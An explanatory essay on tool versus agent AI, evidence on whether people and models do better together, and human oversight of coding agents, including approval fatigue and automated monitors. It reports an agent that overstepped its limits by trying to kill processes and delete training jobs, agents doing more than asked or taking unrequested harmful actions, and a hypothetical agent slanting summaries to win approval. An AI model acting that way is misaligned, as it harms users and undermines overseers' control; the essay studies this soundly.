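*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* traces the dispute to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arguing that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best, but the tool displays the result and the agent takes the action. Karnofsky expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to work like a tool by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a tool AI would be hard to build, and that it wasn't obvious anyone would or should develop AGI that way.

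In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016), Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents. The economic part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law. If a person causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed, and a rival that has removed the person will beat it. Gwern also described how people's role shrank in "advanced chess", where players may use computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the software suggested. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people's main contribution became preparing openings.

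Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find the point on a scale of 1,000 positions where the right answer changes from no to yes. If it gets examples at random, it needs about a thousand. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only ten. In simple problems of this kind, choosing examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

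The best agent can't do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just answer. This assumes, as Gwern notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering how a tool plans. A tool that looks for the best plan must consider everything its owner could use, including the tool itself, which is one of the owner's most powerful resources. The best plan may therefore be to run the tool as an agent.

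Even Google Maps may be less of a tool than Karnofsky thought. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic. Gwern also assumes that Google constantly experiments on users to increase usage, and he calls Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden goal.

These arguments are weaker against someone who deliberately keeps an AI system as a tool. Gwern's proof compares the best possible systems by a given measure of success. It doesn't cover cases where the measure is wrong, which is when that person would most want a system that can't act by itself. Many of the "actions" in the essay also take place inside a computation or during training, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine closely. A system can make all of those choices and still give its answer to a person. Gwern, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, replies that a powerful enough internal search may produce dangerous plans,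 which people who have come to trust the tool may then carry out without checking.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler replied on economic grounds that narrow tools would win in the market despite the benefits of agency. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

### What has changed since 2023

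So far, the market has developed as Gwern predicted. The leading products in 2026 are trained assistants and agents, which someone who follows *Cyborgism* strictly can't use. One of the essay's reasons for avoiding them is now weaker. *Cyborgism* opposed genies and oracles because building them would bring agents closer, but companies have built agents anyway, and one more alignment researcher using an assistant makes little difference. The other reason, that an assistant's preferences may enter a researcher's thinking without her noticing, still applies.

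Claude Mythos Preview is also the unnamed model in Thinking Machines Lab's quotation, which did better on long autonomous runs than in hands-on use. Anthropic says early testers could, for the first time, "set and forget" a model on tasks lasting many hours.

This is weak evidence against augmentation. It comes from a section of staff impressions that Anthropic describes as illustrative, it concerns only software engineering, and the card gives no measurements. A slow model is also bound to frustrate someone waiting at the keyboard, so the result may reflect latency more than the value of human direction. The same section reports that the model's mistakes had become subtler and took longer to verify, and that it occasionally did more than it was asked to. Several engineers said the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to check its work and steer it.

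OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often people intervene when the company's research staff use coding agents. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that its agents still need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The figure also doesn't show that those tasks would have failed without the intervention, which may have been a single message in a long run. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. Even if OpenAI's researchers had done nothing but supervise, they could have spent only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work.

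The two companies' reports are therefore compatible. People hand long stretches of work to agents and occasionally correct them, whereas a Loom user chooses every paragraph. People also keep the largest decisions. OpenAI writes that they still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but even a major decision, such as dropping a project, can take only one sentence.

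### Placing a system

Four questions help distinguish a tool that augments a person from an autonomous agent: who sets the goal, who chooses the next step, who can stop the system, and what does the person see? Labels such as "copilot" and "agent" are a poor guide to how a system works, because companies choose them for marketing.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the next step | Who can stop it | What the person sees |
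|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loom with a base model | the person, who can change it at any branch | the person, from the model's options or her own words | the person, since nothing happens until she chooses | every option she takes the time to read |
| Trained assistant in a chat | the person, within the limits of its training | the assistant within a reply, the person between replies | the person, after any reply | one finished answer |
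| Agent that asks at every step | the person | the agent | the person, before each step | each request, usually without the alternatives |
| Agent on a run of several hours | the person, at the start | the agent | the person, if she notices a problem in time | a log or a final report |
| OpenAI's planned automated researcher | increasingly the system | the system | people, if they keep the means to do so | not yet known |

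Whether a system augments a person or acts for her depends on who sets the goal and who chooses the next step. OpenAI's two milestones differ in who sets the goal. According to Fortune (2026), the company says it now has an "automated research intern", which works on well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated researcher it wants by March 2028 could set its own research questions.

A stop button only helps if a person notices that something is wrong, understands it, and acts before the damage is done. An agent that asks for approval before sending an email gives the person time to do this. If the agent has already sent forty emails by the time the person opens the log, they can only stop it from sending more.

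A system can influence the researcher just through what it shows her. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* proposes that a tool should choose its answer separately from how it presents it. Google Maps, for example, ranks the routes and then draws them. If an agent instead chose the summary most likely to win the researcher's approval, it would be using the summary to influence her, and it might leave out a plan's main drawback. Gwern credits Stuart Armstrong with raising this risk. Bad writing can have a similar effect without any such aim. For example, Claude Mythos Preview tended to leave notes in its code that referred to details the reader didn't have.

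The same product can move between rows of the table in one afternoon. The researcher may start by rewriting every paragraph her assistant offers and end by accepting whole sections unread. She can tell which row she is in by counting how many of the last fifty steps she started or changed.

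## Do people and models achieve more together than apart?

The researcher at the end of the last section accepts whole sections of her assistant's draft unread. Whether she still adds anything depends on what the pair is compared with. A pair shows uplift if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the model alone. Experiments usually find uplift, but on average pairs do worse than the better of the two working alone.

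People working with a model can do better than people alone but worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the model alone 73%, and people who saw the model's answer before deciding 69%. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but using the model alone would have added another 4.

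Suppose a person judges 100 reviews and overrides the model on 20 of them. The experiment's summary doesn't say how often people did this, but 20 is a plausible number. If the model was wrong on 8 of the 20 and right on 12, she corrects 8 mistakes and adds 12, which takes the score from 73 to 69. For any question with two possible answers, the sum is:

pair's accuracy = *a* + *d*(2*q* − 1)

Here *a* is the model's accuracy, *d* is the share of cases in which the person overrides it, and *q* is the share of those overrides in which the model was wrong. She improves on the model only if *q* is above a half. In the example *q* is 40%, so her overrides make the result worse. She does have some sense of when to distrust the model, since it is wrong on only 27% of all reviews and overriding at random would do no better than that.

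The same experimenters also had people identify birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate model. People alone scored 81%, the model alone 73%, and the two together 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of the model's 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures.

There was room for synergy in both tasks. If people and the model made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People working with the model came close to that limit on the birds but fell far short of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

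### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots, and all of them measured the person alone, the model alone and the pair. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a second review in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review.

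Both reviews use Hedges' *g*, which makes scores on different tasks comparable. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for studies with few participants. A *g* of 0.53 in favour of assisted people means the average assisted person would outscore about 70% of unassisted people, if scores follow a bell curve.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
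|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Uplift is clear in both reviews, and so is the shortfall against the better of the two.

Results differ between experiments far more than chance would explain, so an average leaves out a lot. In the 2024 review, when the person was stronger than the model, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the model was stronger, the pair did worse than the model alone by 0.54. People still gained from the model's help when it was stronger, and gained more than when they were the stronger side. A very good model can therefore produce large uplift and negative synergy at once, and a study that leaves out the model's own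 score will report only the uplift.

Results also differed by kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair fell short by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or a picture, the pair came out ahead by 0.19, but only 34 results concerned creation and the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work contains routine parts a model can do well, which leaves the person free for the parts that need insight. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the model each did the whole task and the person then picked an answer.

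They therefore hoped in 2024 that generative AI would bring synergy. The second review found no synergy on average, but dividing the work might help. Pairs did better, compared with both the person alone and the better of the two, when the person and the model handled different parts. Only three experiments in the first review had fixed such a division in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to conclude much.

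This evidence justifies running experiments on dividing work, but little more. Researchers who divide a task between a person and a model may also choose tasks that divide well. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors and call this part of their analysis exploratory.

The 2026 review has other weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Fewer than a tenth of the results include a score for the model working alone, so the finding on synergy comes from a small and possibly unusual group of experiments. Requiring peer review also favours older models, because journals take months to publish.

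"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because experimenters can identify the better one only by testing both. Someone starting a task may not know whether she or the model will do better. The first review also leaves out tasks that a person and a model can do only by working together.

### How long does a person's contribution last?

The formula for overriding shows roughly what happens as a model improves. The person helps only if she is at least *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to override the model when it is wrong as when it is right. With a model that is right 73% of the time, that factor is 2.7. The person in the hotel example overrides 8 of 27 wrong answers and 12 of 73 right ones, a factor of 1.8, so she doesn't help. With a model that is right 95% of the time she needs a factor of 19, and at 99% she needs 99. Her judgement may be as good as ever, but she needs a higher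 factor because the model makes fewer mistakes for her to catch.

A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997. Gwern says that human mistakes increasingly decided games of advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help, from about 2007. If that is right, people could still improve on the computer's moves for about ten years after machines overtook the best human players. Human help in preparing openings stayed useful for longer, probably because players could do it before the game, with time to check each idea against the computer.

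The ten-year figure comes from one informal history and may not apply to other work. Everyone agrees what winning means in chess, but the researcher writing about AI and the American economy partly decides what counts as a good argument, so she can still contribute when a model writes better than she does. Models have also improved faster in the past three years than chess programs did in the 1990s, so the period could be much shorter for tasks with a clear right answer.

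A person might contribute for longer if the model decided when to involve her. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models make that decision. A model and a person each control a figure in a small maze, and the team wins when either figure reaches the exit. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around her own figure. On each turn, the model either moves its own figure or gives the person the move, with or without suggesting a direction.

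Three of the four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve nearly every maze alone. When their own figure was at least as close to the exit as the person's, they kept the first move in 95% to 100% of games. When the person was closer, they gave the person the first move in 78% to 83%. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and showed no such pattern, giving the person the first move in 55% of games when the distances were equal but only 43% when the person was closer.

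A falling rate of human involvement can therefore be a sensible division of labour, as Li and colleagues argue. The experiment doesn't test synergy, because it didn't measure how the people would have done alone, but it does show that the pair could beat the model alone. When the person started five moves from the exit and the model seven, GPT-5.6 Sol's team finished in 5.45 turns on average, while the model alone would have needed at least seven.

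The person contributed a better starting position but very little judgement. Whenever a model gave away the first move, it also suggested a direction. Four of the researchers also played all the human parts, so they knew what the experiment was about. A model with a map can count the steps to the exit, which is much easier than recognising that a researcher has knowledge of graduate hiring that the model lacks.

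### Where the information gets lost

Medical advice gives the most direct evidence that the exchange between person and model can be the bottleneck. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,298 UK adults received descriptions of patients with everyday health problems. Participants had to say what kind of care the patient needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three groups could use a chatbot, each running a different model. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

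Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right kind of care, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Given the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without a chatbot did significantly better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

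Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the information went missing:

| % of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model's side of the conversation with a person | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

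The drop from the first row to the second comes largely from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

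The second drop came between the models' suggestions and people's final answers. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of the conversations, but at best about half of those people included one in their answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people included in their answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than random picks from the model's suggestions.

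Accuracy fell less for advice about what to do, partly because the models were less accurate at this to begin with. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition. That favours long lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The models also date from 2024, and today's might ask better questions. Neither point explains why people with a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than people without one.

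A faster connection probably wouldn't have helped much. People had the whole case in front of them and could send as many messages as they liked. Typing may have discouraged long messages, but the harder problem was knowing which symptoms mattered. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient over the same kind of text exchange, and the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The text channel could therefore carry much more than people sent through it. The comparison isn't quite fair to people, because a model told to act as if it had no medical knowledge may still use some.

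Doctors solve this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what is missing from the information patients give a model, and cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis. A chatbot that asked about the right symptoms would get useful information from patients at a higher rate, even if they typed no faster.

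However, medical expertise doesn't guarantee that a person and a model will do better together than either would alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

Incomplete requests are common outside medicine too. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026, using an automated tool that kept the conversations private. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed a person's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of the conversations with friction, the person left something out and the model then misunderstood. In another 19%, the person alone caused the friction, nearly always by saying too little. Incomplete requests therefore played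 a part in about 30% of all conversations.

Friction can be useful. People tried to fix the problem in 79% of the conversations that had one. Challenging the model's reasoning led to a productive outcome 82% of the time. Rewording the same request was less effective, presumably because it often gave the model no new information.

These figures need some caution because another AI model labelled the conversations, using instructions the researchers had tuned on only ten conversations for each label. The model labelled an outcome "productive" if the conversation appeared to lead to clarification, refinement or learning. Nobody checked whether the resulting contract or computer program was any good.

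When the work goes wrong, the person usually has to fix it, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) found in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, based on 16 interviews with people who build or use such systems at large technology companies. The person works out what went wrong, supplies the missing assumption and steers the model back. Most of the turns in an exchange may be these repairs, even though having many turns makes it look like a partnership. Some teams reduce the burden by having the model restate its assumptions before it starts. If the researcher's assistant said that it took "wages" to mean wages before adjusting for inflation, she could correct it in three words without first reading four pages.

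### Do experienced programmers work faster with AI?

The medical cases and mazes were new to the people who took part, but *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial with experts doing their own work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Most were small enough to finish in an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, such as the code editor Cursor Pro. Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools.

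The developers believed that AI had made them faster, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*. They could not easily check this, because nobody does the same task twice from scratch. Suppose a developer thinks a job would take her an hour without AI, and she finishes it in 50 minutes with AI. She concludes that she saved 17% of her time, but that figure depends entirely on her guess of an hour, which she never gets to test. If the job would really have taken her 42 minutes, AI made it take 19% longer.

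She may also remember a page of code that appeared in seconds better than the time she spent waiting, reading and correcting, which came in small pieces. Work that feels easier may also seem shorter, even when it takes no less time. METR didn't establish which of these explains the error, but it warns that developers' own reports of large speedups can be quite unreliable.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. For developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate is 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

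METR considers even these estimates unreliable. By then, many developers were unwilling to work without AI, which the trial required them to do on a random share of their tasks. Developers also held back some tasks they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI cuts the time for half of them by 40% and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If she keeps the first half out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing them without AI, the trial measures a saving of zero.

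Time per task has also become a poor measure. If each task takes an hour, a developer running three agents at once can finish three tasks in that hour, which triples her throughput without changing the time per task.

METR concludes that AI probably sped up these developers by late 2025, but that the trial can't show by how much. Bowley complains that people were already quoting the 18% speedup as a finding. It would also be a mistake to keep quoting the 19% slowdown as if it described today's tools.

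The two trials provide little evidence about coupling, because both compare AI with no AI. Between the first trial and the second, the models improved, and many developers moved from working alongside a model in an editor to handing jobs to several agents. If developers did get faster, either change could be the reason. Neither trial measured what an agent would have achieved alone, so they can't show synergy. Time per task also doesn't include any extra time someone may later spend reviewing the code.

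### What happens when only the interface changes?

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the model the same and changed what one side could see. Common ground is what two partners both know and know that they share, such as which piece they mean by "the spiral". The other studies changed something else or nothing at all:

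| Study | What it compared | Model's score alone? | Changed the interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | pair, person and model | yes | only between experiments |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | pair and person | in 171 of 1,955 results | only between experiments |
| Li and colleagues | three pairs of starting positions | yes | no |
| Bean and colleagues | a chatbot and people's usual sources | yes | no |
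| Shao and colleagues | nothing, they observed ordinary use | no | no |
| METR, both trials | AI and no AI | no | no |
| Poelitz and colleagues | a shared and an unshared view | no | yes |

The two reviews offer some indirect evidence, because some of their experiments widened the channel from model to person by showing an explanation along with the model's answer. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, people gained more from the model's help when it came with an explanation. Generative models may give more useful explanations than older systems did, or the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Comparing separate experiments can't show which is true.

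Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people each solve puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One partner, the Helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces and wrote instructions for rebuilding it. The other, the Worker, had to follow them using a set of 24 pieces, some of them very alike. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress with each message.

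Pairs with the shared picture solved significantly more puzzles than pairs without it, using about as many words. The picture let the Helper spot and correct a wrong piece immediately. Pairs without it had to find mistakes by talking, and mostly they didn't. They asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer corrections than pairs with the picture, although they needed both more. Human pairs in earlier experiments instead talked more when they couldn't see each other's work.

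GPT-4.1 was part of the problem. When one Worker asked whether a piece was in the right place, the model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, then gave the next instruction. In another pair, a person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, but in the next puzzle it placed the same piece without rotating it, and she had to correct it again. Pairs didn't solve more puzzles as they went along, with or without the picture. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them, for instance by picking up the ID numbers it used for the pieces.

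This is good evidence that a richer connection can help a pair get more right. The kind of extra information also matters. Poelitz and colleagues cite research on people repairing a bicycle with a partner's help. Pairs were about 25% faster side by side than at a distance, but adding video to an audio link made no significant difference. They conclude that a view of the work is often more useful than a view of the partner's face. If this holds for models, the researcher would probably get more help by pointing her camera at the chart than at herself.

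The experiment was small, with ten people for each combination of role and view, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. Neither partner could have solved the puzzle alone, because one had the pattern and the other had the pieces, so the pair's success doesn't show that a person would add anything to a model that had both. Poelitz and colleagues also didn't test the effect of speed. The picture arrived only when the Worker sent a message. A continuous stream like Thinking Machines Lab's might have helped more, or it might have made no difference on a static puzzle.

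## Does closer contact help people oversee models?

When Poelitz and colleagues let one partner see the other's puzzle, those pairs caught wrong pieces that other pairs left in place. This illustrates the argument for close contact as a form of oversight. A person who takes part in the work sees mistakes as they happen, knows how the work reached its present state, and can redirect it easily. The objection is that a model produces more than she can follow, so she ends up approving things out of habit. The published data mostly support this objection when she only approves or rejects each step, but close contact looks better when she has a decision of her own to make.

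### What a person gains by taking part

Suppose an agent is writing the researcher's report on AI and the American economy, forty paragraphs in all, and somewhere along the way it starts confusing wages before inflation with wages after inflation. Everything from there on is wrong. If the slip is equally likely to come in any paragraph, and she checks after every *k* paragraphs, she has to throw away on average:

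wasted paragraphs = (*k* + 1)/2

If she reads only the finished report, the model writes an average of 20.5 paragraphs from the slip onward, counting the one that contains it, before she can catch it. Reading after every ten paragraphs cuts that average to 5.5, and reading each paragraph as it appears cuts it to 1. Four checks therefore bring most of the gain, and going from four to forty saves only another 4.5 paragraphs. These figures assume that she notices the slip when she reads it.

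She is more likely to notice if she has what psychologists call situation awareness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of things. If she picked the wage series herself, she knows that it isn't adjusted for inflation and that a 5% rise may mean very little. Someone who first opens the report at paragraph 30 has to work this out from the text.

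In research on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that agents do more good work for people who understand more about the task. But these people may simply give better instructions, so the finding doesn't show that they catch more errors.

### More than anyone can read

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 3,000 a minute, or about 2,250 English words by the usual rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word. The average adult reads 238 words a minute, so the agent writes about nine times as fast as its overseer can read, and the overseer also needs time to think about what she has read.

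Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they all wrote nonstop at 50 tokens a second, it would take about 284,000 people reading round the clock to keep up. In practice, agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, and nobody needs to read most of their notes. But even if they wrote only 1% of the time, keeping up would take about 2,800 people reading round the clock.

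Counting actions instead of words makes the job look more manageable. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. A person who needed ten seconds to judge a decision could keep up with eight agents, so 3,750 people on duty could review every decision. Ten seconds is probably too short, because a reviewer often can't understand a command without knowing what the agent did in the previous fifty commands.

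Anthropic leaves nearly all of this checking to software. One automated monitor looks at every action before it runs, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. Anthropic's staff also look at the results of the agents they direct, so these cases aren't the only human oversight. Still, The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

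There is also an incentive to check less, since any measure like Loosmore's leverage ratio counts an hour of checking purely as a cost.

### What people do with permission requests

Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier company figure that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

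A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped looking. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people were looking, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands past its classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. The company published the totals and the two cells where person and classifier disagreed, and the other two follow by subtraction:

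| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones a second check needs to catch.

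Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these results, and the test favours the classifier in some ways. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is not reassuring, because the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

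The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had mostly chosen their own mode and another model graded the harm.

The same users who approve 97% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and each covers a whole piece of work. A plan also concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the model does, whereas a permission request typically concerns the effect of a single command, which she may not understand. Some rejections will reflect taste rather than caught errors, but they still show that people are reading the plans and redirecting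 the model.

In August Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers, and an October update to the announcement extends it to most Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who knows a decision is important, and who faces two a day instead of two hundred, may well do better than the testers did, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

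### An irony from 1983

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that designers automate what they can and leave the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks, to the operator. Often her main job is to monitor the plant and take over if it fails. But she no longer does the easy, routine work that kept her in practice and aware of the plant's state, so she is least prepared when she has to step in and handle the hardest problems.

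Mitchell and colleagues think the same thing is happening to people who use AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their account starts with the user's two roles. The researcher wants her report finished by Friday, but she also has to check the agent and may have to stop it from finishing. Each request for approval interrupts work on the report so that she can check the agent, and after enough requests she approves without reading.

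Automation bias then makes her more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. So does anchoring, because she sees the agent's answer before forming her own. She also loses situation awareness as she moves from doing the work to watching it. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found experienced developers taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, or assuming code was correct because it passed its tests. Over months, in this account, she does less of the work herself and loses some of the skill she needs to spot mistakes.

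Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a confident, skimmable summary, training will reward such summaries, which make the next reviewer less likely to look further. This could happen without any developer intending it. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem.

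### How strong is the evidence?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with about 160 references and no experiment of its own, so its claims depend on the sources it cites, which vary widely in quality. For approval fatigue, it cites Anthropic's description, an anonymous author's online encyclopedia of coding patterns, a working paper on attacks against agents, and a 2013 study of boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles. The vehicle study is proper research on a related job. Anthropic's experiment on permission requests is better evidence for approval fatigue than any of these sources.

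One of Mitchell and colleagues' main sources on skill loss is an observational study of colonoscopy at several hospitals, which looked at doctors' performance after they had worked with AI. Something else that changed over the same period could explain part of the result. Another source is a working paper that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That might mean their abilities were declining, or just that they were doing less of the work at the time. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on blog posts by people who noticed their own attention slipping. These are useful, but they can't show how common the problem is.

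Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues describe, provide stronger evidence. Developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they saved no significant time. They failed to gain a skill rather than losing one, but that may matter just as much for oversight, because a person who never learned to debug can't check an agent's debugging.

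The most important missing evidence is a study that follows the same people for months while they supervise agents and measures how many errors they catch. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. That drop is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who saw a dangerous command late may have differed from those who saw one early. The experiment didn't test whether people lose skill, which would take longer.

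Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for habits to catch up. The approval figures suggest that people have adapted, mainly by approving more and writing rules that suppress requests for approval. Some of this is sensible if the models have become more reliable, but it isn't the same as learning to judge how far to trust them.

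Another objection is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose several such improvements themselves. But they point out that explanations can be wrong or lead people to trust a system more than they should, and that no display helps someone who has been reviewing for six hours.

The last objection is that models will become so well aligned that nobody needs to watch them. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't produce such models if those people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic reports a recent case in which one of its agents, during a long session, tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier stopped it. This supports the need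 for some kind of check, but it doesn't show that the check has to be a person.
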